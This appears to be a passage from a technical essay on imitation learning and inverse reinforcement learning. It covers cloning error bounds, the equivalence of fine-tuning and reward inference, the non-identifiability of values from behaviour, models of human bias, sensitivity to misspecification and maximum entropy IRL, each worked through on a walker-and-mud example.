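With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the copier departs from the demonstrator in at most 1.7% of runs, with 95% confidence, regardless of how long each run is. If a departure reduces the total reward of a run by at most $R$, the average loss per run is at most $0.017R$.

This loss doesn't grow with the length of the task if two conditions hold. First, the amount at stake, $R$, must not grow with the task's length. It stays fixed in a task that only succeeds or fails at the end, but it grows on the cliff, because a copier that falls loses one unit for every remaining step. Second, the set of candidate policies must not grow either, which usually means using one policy at every step instead of learning a new one for each. Foster and colleagues' full result also covers policies that choose among actions at random, provided the copier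 is trained by maximum likelihood, which is how developers already train language models. In their experiments the loss didn't grow with the length of the task, and on Atari games it shrank slightly.

The argument also needs a copier that can reproduce the demonstrator's actions exactly. A language model can pick the same token as a person, but a robot copying a steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out if nobody interferes. The recordings may be consistent with two different systems that need different corrections. A simple copier that imitates the expert closely enough on the recordings will then destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a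 system, the learned policies eventually did worse than random commands or no commands.

This result does not favour IRL, though, because it applies to every method that learns only from the recordings, including IRL without access to the environment. Some of the remedies are also forms of copying. The copier can commit to several actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking, or use a more flexible policy. With sufficiently varied demonstrations, even plain cloning avoids the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports exponential gains from two of these remedies.

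### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

For language models, copying demonstrations and inferring a reward from them can be the same computation. Li, Vu and colleagues proved in *Beyond Imitation* (October 2025) that supervised fine-tuning optimises the same objective as a version of inverse soft-Q learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that searches over the long-run values of actions instead of over rewards.

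The proof starts from how a language model chooses a token. Given the text so far, $s$, the model computes a score $Q(s, a)$ for every possible next token $a$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s, a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s, a)}$$

This is the formula for noisy rationality, so the scores can serve as long-run values. $Q(s,a)$ is then the total reward an agent expects if it writes $a$ next, including the bonus for randomness in its later choices. $V(s)$ is the corresponding value of the text so far, before the agent has chosen a token.

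If $Q$ is a long-run value, it must equal the reward for the present token plus the value of the text that results. Without discounting, any set of scores therefore implies a reward for every token:

$$r(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

IRL now looks for the reward function under which the demonstrator does best compared with an ideal noisily rational agent. The demonstrator's return is the sum of the rewards along the recorded text. The ideal agent's return, including its bonus for randomness, is the value of the prompt, $V(s_0)$. For a text of $H$ tokens, the objective to maximise is

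$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big(Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) - V(s_0)\right]$$

The last step is to add and subtract $V(s_t)$ in each term of the sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big(Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)\big) + \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big(V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_0) - V(s_H)$$

In the second sum, every value except the first and the last cancels. The last, $V(s_H)$, is 0 because no reward can follow a finished text, and the first, $V(s_0)$, cancels with the $V(s_0)$ that the objective already subtracts. This leaves only the log-probability of the recorded tokens, which is exactly what supervised fine-tuning maximises.

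The yard is a small example of this. The copier learned to go around with probability 0.9, and the reward learner found that the two routes differ in return by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Each number can be computed from the other.

The proof relies on text having known, deterministic dynamics. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the next state in the formula for the reward is the one in the recording, and the values cancel exactly in every demonstration. If chance affected the next state, $Q$ would contain an average over all possible next states, while each recording would show only one of them. The values would then cancel only on average over many recordings. To extract the reward from the scores, a developer would also need to know the probability of each next state, which cloning does not require.

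Li and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model already contains a reward function that gives each token its own reward. To illustrate this, they altered one digit in a correct calculation of overtime pay. The reward they built from the model's probabilities was low at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens.

The equivalence also supports the conclusion that the reward adds nothing. The implied reward differs from the model's log-probability only by the terms $V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$, which cancel over a whole text and so do not affect which policy is best. An agent that maximised this reward with the same bonus for randomness would reproduce the copier exactly. Without the bonus, it would write whichever text the copier considers most probable. When Li and colleagues used the raw log-probabilities as a reward for further training, the models won only 40% to 51% of comparisons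 with the plain copier. The improvements they report came from a modified reward, which subtracts the log-probabilities of a half-trained version of the model.

I find the less flattering conclusion more convincing, but it applies only when the reward function can take any form. Li and colleagues' proof places no penalty or other limit on the reward function. Some reward function can then explain any policy the copier might learn, so inferring the reward can't narrow down the policy. Most uses of IRL restrict the reward, for example to a weighted sum of a few features. Swamy and colleagues count this as one of the method's main benefits, because it narrows the choice to policies that are nearly optimal for some reward function in a small set. If the walker dislikes effort, no pair of weights on steps and mud would make it prefer a longer dry route to a shorter dry one. Given that dislike,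 a reward learner can rule out the habit without demonstrations from every square.

Li and colleagues also prove that errors in the inferred reward stay in proportion to errors in the policy. But this proof requires a penalty on the reward function, and the equivalence holds only without one, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the reward implied by ordinary fine-tuning.

### Improvements count as errors

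The cloning objective is highest when the copier behaves exactly like the demonstrator, so any improvement on the demonstrator's behaviour lowers it. For the ten crossings of the yard, the objective is $9 \log q + \log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of going around. It is about −3.3 at $q = 0.9$ and −4.7 at $q = 0.99$. It is minus infinity for a machine that goes around every time, even if the single muddy crossing was a mistake.

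A developer can avoid this by training the copier as usual and then having it always take its most probable action. In the yard, the copier then goes around every time, just like a machine that maximises the inferred reward. Under noisy rationality, the walker's most common choice is also the best one, so the reward learner has no advantage as long as the options stay the same.

Inferring a reward has an advantage over copying when there are new options, such as laying planks across the mud, because a system that only copies has no way to judge them. A similar problem arises when a developer samples ten answers from a language model and wants to keep the best. A copier can rank them only by how probable they are, and the most probable answer may not be the most useful. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a separate reward model can filter out the poor ones.

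Copying can still be a good way to start. Swamy and colleagues' 2021 paper lists superhuman play in Go among the successes of imitation learning. The program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself, with winning as the reward.

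## The view that behaviour does not determine values

AlphaGo could surpass the players it copied because the rules of Go determine who has won. Most of what people care about has no such rule, and some researchers doubt that one can be inferred from behaviour. They think that even a complete record of what people do is consistent with countless accounts of what they want, and that more data or faster computers won't rule out any of these accounts.

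### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano posed this doubt as a problem in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which later became part of the *Value Learning* sequence. Suppose a researcher has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable representation of something reasonably close to what that person wants. The problem is "easy" because data and computation are unlimited, as in ambitious value learning. Christiano still considered it wide open, and thought it would be very hard even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

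A machine can copy the person perfectly using only the table, by looking up what the person would do and doing it. A reward function is useful only if the machine is to do better than the person. To do better, the machine has to depart from the table where the entries are mistakes, but the table doesn't show which entries those are. For example, it doesn't show whether the walker's single muddy crossing was a mistake or a good choice made for a hidden reason.

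An error model describes how a person's behaviour departs from what would serve them best. Christiano called it "the main affair", because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour the machine keeps and which it throws out. Predictive accuracy, the usual basis for choosing a model in machine learning, can't be used to choose an error model, because a model that predicted the person perfectly would only reproduce the table of what they do. Accuracy doesn't distinguish what the person wants from what they get wrong.

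The error models in use are simple, typically noisy rationality. Christiano objected that people are not rational agents who make random errors. Evolution shaped the processes behind their decisions, so the most principled answer to the question of what a human brain optimises may be something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to learn. He thought advances in cognitive science were more likely to show that this question was badly posed than to answer it.

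He made an exception for narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubted that this approach would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. He also expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and match experts. The success of language models trained on human text supports that expectation, but such progress doesn't supply the error model.

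### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised the puzzle. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the person's reward function and $p$ is a planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and confusions. A pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Like Christiano, they assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, so observing more behaviour would not help it.

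They prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. To see this, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

In their setting, a policy always picks the same action in a given state, so suppose the walker goes around the mud every time. A sensible account is that the walker plans well and dislikes mud, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$ as before. The returns are then −6 through the mud and −5 around it. Four other accounts fit the behaviour just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the top three in the table degenerate.

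| Account | Planner | Reward | What a machine serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Goes around, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each step the walker in fact takes, 0 for any other | Exactly what the walker does |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each step the walker in fact takes, 0 for any other | Anything the walker would not do |
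| Reversed | Picks the route with the lowest return | 1 for each step, and a further 3 for crossing the mud | Lead the walker through the mud |

In the reversed account, the muddy route is worth 6 to the walker and the dry one 5, but the walker reliably picks the worse one. In the greedy account, a machine that maximises the inferred reward just copies the walker, which is the mimicry that Christiano described.

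Watching the walker in other yards doesn't help, because each account can also cover the walker's behaviour there. The problem is less severe when the demonstrator is rational, because observations in enough different environments can largely remove the ambiguity that remains.

To measure the possible damage, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, which is the return a machine misses by following a policy $\pi$ when the true reward function is $R$:

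$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best achievable value under $R$, and $V^\pi_R$ is the value of the machine's policy. Drawing on an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they state that for any policy the machine could choose,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

To see why, take the reward function $R'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that together produce the largest possible regret, $M$. Under $R'$, the best policy earns $M$ more than $\pi'$, and the machine's policy $\pi$ earns an amount between the two. The gap between the best policy and $\pi$ is the regret of $\pi$ under $R'$. Reversing the reward makes $\pi'$ better than $\pi$ by the gap between them, so the regret of $\pi$ under $-R'$ is at least that gap. The two gaps add up to $M$, so at least one of the regrets is $M/2$ or more.

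In the yard, suppose one route is better by $M$ and the machine cannot tell which. If it always goes around, it could lose $M$ on every crossing. If it tosses a coin, it loses $M/2$ on average whichever route is better, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case average loss. This worst-case bound ignores how likely each reward function is. Most people would dismiss the reversed account as absurd, but they would have to base that judgement on something other than the walker's behaviour.

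### A preference for simplicity

Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any finite set of observations. They usually deal with it by preferring simpler theories, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor doesn't help here. They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

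A short program can turn any compatible pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Another short program can turn the policy into each of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner, for example, is just the policy with an instruction to ignore the input. If the shortest program for the walker's policy takes 1,000 bits and each conversion adds 20, then every compatible pair takes at least 980 bits and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,020, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. The reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one because it only adds two changes of sign.

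Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason they give is that a full account would have to specify how strong each bias is. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions, so any account contains choices that the policy doesn't determine. They also point out that people have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

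These reasons are plausible, but much of the argument holds without them. If the sensible account were as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity would still give no reason to prefer it. The tie in simplicity between the sensible account and its reverse doesn't depend on the conjecture.

A more technical objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair, and Occam's razor would then select it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, defined as one where the conversions add at most a constant $c$ to the length, and $c$ seems intuitively low. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and theirs includes exactly the assumption their proof needs.

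The objection still does little to show that Occam's razor can identify human values. The conversions consist of operations such as finding a maximum or changing a sign, which take a line or so in any ordinary programming language. A language in which human values were short to describe and these operations were long would have to include a description of human values, so whoever chose it would have solved the problem without Occam's razor.

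Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though only in outline, that other measures of complexity also fail to rule out the degenerate pairs. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy account, whose planner has to run the walker's policy once for every possible action, but it doesn't penalise the indifferent account, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a combination that uses the indifferent account in half of the states and the greedy account in the rest.

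### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a reward learner must make assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, because no observation of behaviour can supply them. They call these assumptions normative, and compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Assumptions good enough for everyday life therefore exist, and some are very weak. For example, the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed account, although it doesn't settle whether the walker's one muddy crossing was a mistake.

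Asking people what they want still requires such assumptions, because speech is behaviour and Christiano's table already contains everything the person would say. "I shouldn't have gone through the mud" is evidence of a mistake only if people's remarks about themselves tend to be true. A reader of Christiano's essay proposed that when a preference is unclear, a machine should protect the person's ability to act for themselves. That may be a good rule, but it comes from the reader's values, not from the table.

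Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the agent instead. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his confidence. This would work only if the variables in the code meant what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables.

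Finding the right reward function would also create a problem. If the walker isn't fully rational, a machine that knows this function can increase the reward by taking over the walker's decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture self-determination, so the reward function would have to include it.

### Modelling the mistakes

Researchers who still want to infer rewards can express their normative assumptions as a model of specific human biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. Its motivating example is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random noise would predict the smoking accurately but infer that the person values it.

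They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1 + kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ and days as steps, \$100 now beats \$110 tomorrow, which counts for only \$55. But \$110 in 31 days, which counts for about \$3.44, beats \$100 in 30 days, which counts for about \$3.23. A person who discounts this way makes plans and later abandons them.

In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Suppose she discounts each option by dividing its value by one plus the number of steps to it. The donut is worth 10 to her, the shop is 3 steps from her starting point and the café is 5. At the start, the donut's discounted value is 10/4, or 2.5. She heads for the café only if its value divided by 6 is more than 2.5, so the café must be worth more than 15. At the shop door, the donut has its full value of 10, while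 the café, still 2 steps away, is discounted to a third of its value. She goes in only if that third is less than 10, so the café must be worth less than 30. A learner that knows about this bias can infer that Alice values the café at between 15 and 30, and so prefers it to the donut she ate.

The learner doesn't know in advance which bias the agent has. Evans and colleagues start with a probability distribution over the agent's preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting and amount of noise, then use Bayes' rule to infer all of them together from the observed route. They also distinguish naive agents like Alice, who fail to foresee the temptation, from sophisticated ones, who take a longer route to avoid it.

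They then compared the model's conclusions with people's in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 people rated explanations of the two kinds of route, after seeing evidence that the agent preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and to avoiding it.
- In the second, 31 people explained the naive route and 40 the sophisticated one in their own words, without being told what the agent knew or liked. The model and the people agreed on the three leading explanations, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.
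- In the third, 50 people saw an agent choose the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so, give or take 7 points. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts.

The third result shows that people don't just count choices. But 54% is not clearly different from an even split, so it is weak evidence that they saw a preference for the café. The experiments also use human judgement as the standard of correctness. They show that a program can reproduce some of the normative assumptions people share once researchers build in the right list of biases, but they don't test whether those assumptions are true.

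A person's bias can even help the learner infer rewards, if the learner knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the learner can infer nothing about them from its behaviour. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one is larger.

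### Separating beliefs from preferences

False beliefs are especially hard to distinguish from preferences. The walker may go around the mud because he or she dislikes it, or wrongly believes it is deep enough to lose a shoe in. In the second case, a machine that knows the mud is shallow should lead the walker straight across.

In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust count the unknowns. A policy for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions contains $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about the dynamics contain far more:

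$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|$$

For a small problem with 10 states and 3 actions, the policy supplies 20 numbers and the learner has to find 321. Nearly all of the extra unknowns describe the person's beliefs about the dynamics. Economists usually remove these unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true dynamics. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions implicitly make the same assumption, even though they have no explicit model of the dynamics.

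Researchers can relax this assumption if they know the reward. Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied professional tennis players, whose reward can reasonably be set at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They fixed this reward, placed some restrictions on the form the players' beliefs could take, and used the players' choices of where to serve to infer what they believed about their chances. They attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Outside games and sports, though, researchers are usually trying to find the reward, so they can't fix it in advance.

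Hoiles and colleagues (2020) take another approach, inferring a person's cost of attention together with their reward. They assume that people choose how much to find out about a situation before they act. Rawat and Rust nevertheless find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether people settle for poor choices because they can't optimise or because they hold irrational beliefs.

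### Learning the mistakes from data

Listing biases by hand is risky because the list may be wrong. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline despite several late nights because the student underestimated the work. A learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

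Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Once they had trained it to plan like the demonstrator, they could hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's behaviour. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they needed further assumptions. They assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

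The demonstrators were programs in random grid worlds of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal and five had biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each of the six also had a version that chose partly at random. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations, and for the method that relied on known rewards, 7,000 of these included the true reward. The researchers then planned optimally for each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

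| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed it was noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned its planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row is close to an experimental test of the theorem. Nothing in this version pushed the planner towards rationality, so the network could settle on almost any compatible pair of planner and rewards, and the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless. Yet it was the best version at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. It was also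 the more accurate of the two for all five biases. A developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy, as is normal in machine learning, would pick the version that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

Shah and colleagues were more pessimistic about learning biases than the table suggests, because a neural planner is only approximate. With an exact planner and an optimal demonstrator, the inferred reward earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. They concluded that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

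Their detailed results support this only for demonstrators that don't act at random. For those six, the exact planner averaged about 96% and the planner learned from known rewards about 87%. For the six that chose partly at random, the exact planner averaged about 48% and the learned planner about 92%, so a wrong assumption about noise reduced performance more than an imperfect network did. People are both biased and noisy, but the study included no people, and it would be hard to find 7,000 tasks in which someone already knew a person's true reward.

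### When the model of people is wrong

Any practical error model will be partly wrong. How much this matters depends on the kind of error, as Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed. Let $f$ be the model that the learner assumes, $g$ the process that really produces the person's behaviour, and $R^*$ the person's true reward function. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function $R_h$ that satisfies

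$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

Skalse and Abate consider two standards for an acceptable $R_h$: it should make the same policies optimal as $R^*$ does, or, more strictly, it should rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a learner meets the chosen standard when its model of the person is correct. They proved that it also meets the standard when the model is wrong if and only if $g(R) = f(t(R))$, where $t$ is some change to the reward function that the standard counts as harmless. This means the person must behave as the model predicts for a harmlessly altered reward.

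Misjudging the amount of noise passes this test. If the walker is twice as noisy as the learner assumes, it behaves as an agent with the assumed noise would if every reward were halved. Halving them all doesn't change the order of the policies, so the learner gets only the scale of the rewards wrong.

A learner that misjudges a systematic bias can infer the wrong values. Suppose that $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$, so the muddy route is better, at −4 against −5 for the dry route. But the walker always expects mud to be three times as unpleasant as it turns out to be, and so compares −6 with −5. Under noisy rationality, the walker goes around about 73% of the time. The learner infers that the dry route is better by 1 unit, when it is actually worse by 1 unit. Observing more crossings would make the learner more confident in this wrong conclusion.

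The 2022 framework classifies an inferred reward as either acceptable or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error. Skalse and Abate remove the differences between two reward functions that don't affect the order of policies, then rescale what remains. This gives a distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both functions rank policies in the same order. The plain numerical distance between reward functions would be misleading, because multiplying all rewards by a million produces a huge distance without changing any decision, while a very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate call a model $\epsilon$-robust to a particular departure from that model if the inferred reward is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one.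 Their analysis suggests that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

This can happen when a walker is almost indifferent between the routes. Suppose the walker's true reward would lead to the dry route 49% of the time, but a slight habit that the model leaves out raises this to 51%. The inferred preference then changes sign. If the choice of route is all that matters, the inferred reward is the exact opposite of the true one, at the maximum distance of 1. The rescaling exaggerates the error here, because the routes differ by only 0.04 units and a machine that picked the wrong one would do the walker almost no harm. The danger is greater if a machine could act on the inferred preference on a large scale, by spreading or clearing mud all over town.

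Hong and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They derived a bound on the error in the inferred reward and worked it out for particular biases, such as short-sightedness and false beliefs about the dynamics. Their experiments in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, also gave encouraging results. Skalse and Abate object that the bound uses the misleading numerical distance, assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, and in many cases depends on a technical condition that Hong and colleagues don't show to be typical. These are serious objections to relying on the bound for ambitious value learning, but they matter less in a narrow task with a few well-chosen features, where a single best fit is more plausible.

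A learner's errors about which options a person had may matter as much as its errors about how the person thinks. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who show that a learner that is wrong about the available options can sometimes fail catastrophically. For example, if a hedge hid the muddy direct route from a walker who took a longer one, a learner that assumed the walker had seen the direct route would infer a dislike of mud, even though mud played no part in the choice.

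### Bounding the mistakes

A learner may not need a model of a demonstrator's mistakes if it knows how large they can be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator a declared limit $\epsilon$ on how far their behaviour can fall short of optimal. The learner keeps exactly the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

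Suppose one walker always takes the muddy route, another always goes around, and each loses at most 0.5 units per crossing compared with the best choice. The muddy walker's limit implies that $w_2 - 2w_1$ is at most 0.5, and the other walker's implies that it is at least −0.5. The two routes must therefore be nearly equal in value, and this follows without any assumption about why either walker chose as they did. Kim and colleagues proved that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of reward functions that remain possible, provided the limits are true. They also proved that with enough variety among demonstrators, the set can converge on the right reward function even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.

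They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so 0 is a perfect score. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method based on noisy rationality barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past most of the shortcuts.

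They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five tools, with five demonstrators who could each use one tool correctly. The resulting model rated a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for the standard method. A reward function that gave every answer the same score would have reached 50%.

The method still relies on normative assumptions. A constant reward function makes every demonstrator optimal, so it is consistent with any set of limits, much like the zero reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent pair. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. The limits are also assumptions about how well people pursue what they want. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting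 with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out tests. A developer can do this for arithmetic, where the right answers are available, but testing a city design would require already knowing what people want, which is what the developer set out to learn.

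## Why each inference step contains a reinforcement learning problem

Christiano's puzzle assumes unlimited computing power, but in practice computing power is limited. Supervised learning has improved steadily as datasets and models have grown. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) observes that IRL has largely missed out on such gains, mainly because planning is hard to scale. With a few exceptions, IRL methods solve a reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the reward.

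These methods use an outer loop that adjusts the reward estimate and an inner loop that finds the best policy for the current estimate. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship algorithm, for example, runs reinforcement learning again for each new set of reward weights. In maximum entropy IRL, one of the most widely used methods, a short derivation shows where the inner loop comes from.

### Maximum entropy IRL

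Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to remove an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's approach, where many kinds of behaviour can match the demonstrator's average feature totals. Suppose the yard had another dry route, also 5 steps long, on the far side of the mud. A walker who crossed the mud on one trip in ten could divide the other nine trips between the dry routes in any way and still average 4.8 steps and 0.1 mud crossings.

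Ziebart and colleagues choose the most evenly spread distribution that matches the averages, so as not to assume any preference that the features don't imply. With two dry routes, each would get 45%. They measure spread by entropy, which for a distribution $P$ over paths $\xi$ is

$$H(P) = -\sum_{\xi} P(\xi) \log P(\xi)$$

Let $f(\xi)$ be the list of a path's feature totals and $\tilde f$ the demonstrator's average totals. The problem is to maximise $H(P)$ while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1 and the expected features at $\tilde f$. The standard technique gives each constraint a multiplier, here $\lambda$ for the sum and one weight in $w$ for each feature, and sets the derivative with respect to each $P(\xi)$ to zero:

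$$-\log P(\xi) - 1 + \lambda + w \cdot f(\xi) = 0$$

Solving for $P(\xi)$ and choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{w \cdot f(\xi')}$$

The multipliers act as reward weights, and $w \cdot f(\xi)$ is the path's return. The model applies noisy rationality to whole paths: paths with equal returns are equally likely, and a path is about 2.7 times as likely as one whose return is lower by 1.

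The formula assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When chance affects the outcomes, the exact distribution is generally impractical to compute, so Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that treats chance as having little effect on behaviour. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) credits Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, with correcting one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks.

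To find the weights, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths:

$$L(w) = w \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(w)$$

The derivative of $w \cdot \tilde f$ is $\tilde f$. The derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is

$$\frac{1}{Z(w)} \sum_{\xi} f(\xi) \, e^{w \cdot f(\xi)} = \sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid w) \, f(\xi)$$

so the gradient, which tells the learner how to change each weight, is

$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde f - \sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid w) \, f(\xi)$$

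This is the demonstrator's average features minus the features expected from an agent with the current weights. As *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, $L$ is concave, so the learner cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. At the global maximum, the expected features equal the demonstrator's, and Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies.

### Where the planning comes in

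The learner can compute $\tilde f$ once, from the recordings. To compute the expected features, it has to work out how an agent with the current weights would behave, because nobody has recorded such an agent.

That task is a reinforcement learning problem. Take any distribution $P$ over paths and add its entropy to its expected return. Since $w \cdot f(\xi) = \log P(\xi \mid w) + \log Z(w)$, the total is

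$$\sum_{\xi} P(\xi) \, w \cdot f(\xi) + H(P) = \log Z(w) - \sum_{\xi} P(\xi) \log \frac{P(\xi)}{P(\xi \mid w)}$$

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $P(\xi)$ equals $P(\xi \mid w)$ for every path. The distribution in the gradient, $P(\xi \mid w)$, therefore maximizes expected return plus a bonus for randomness. To compute the gradient, the learner has to find the best policy for the current reward.

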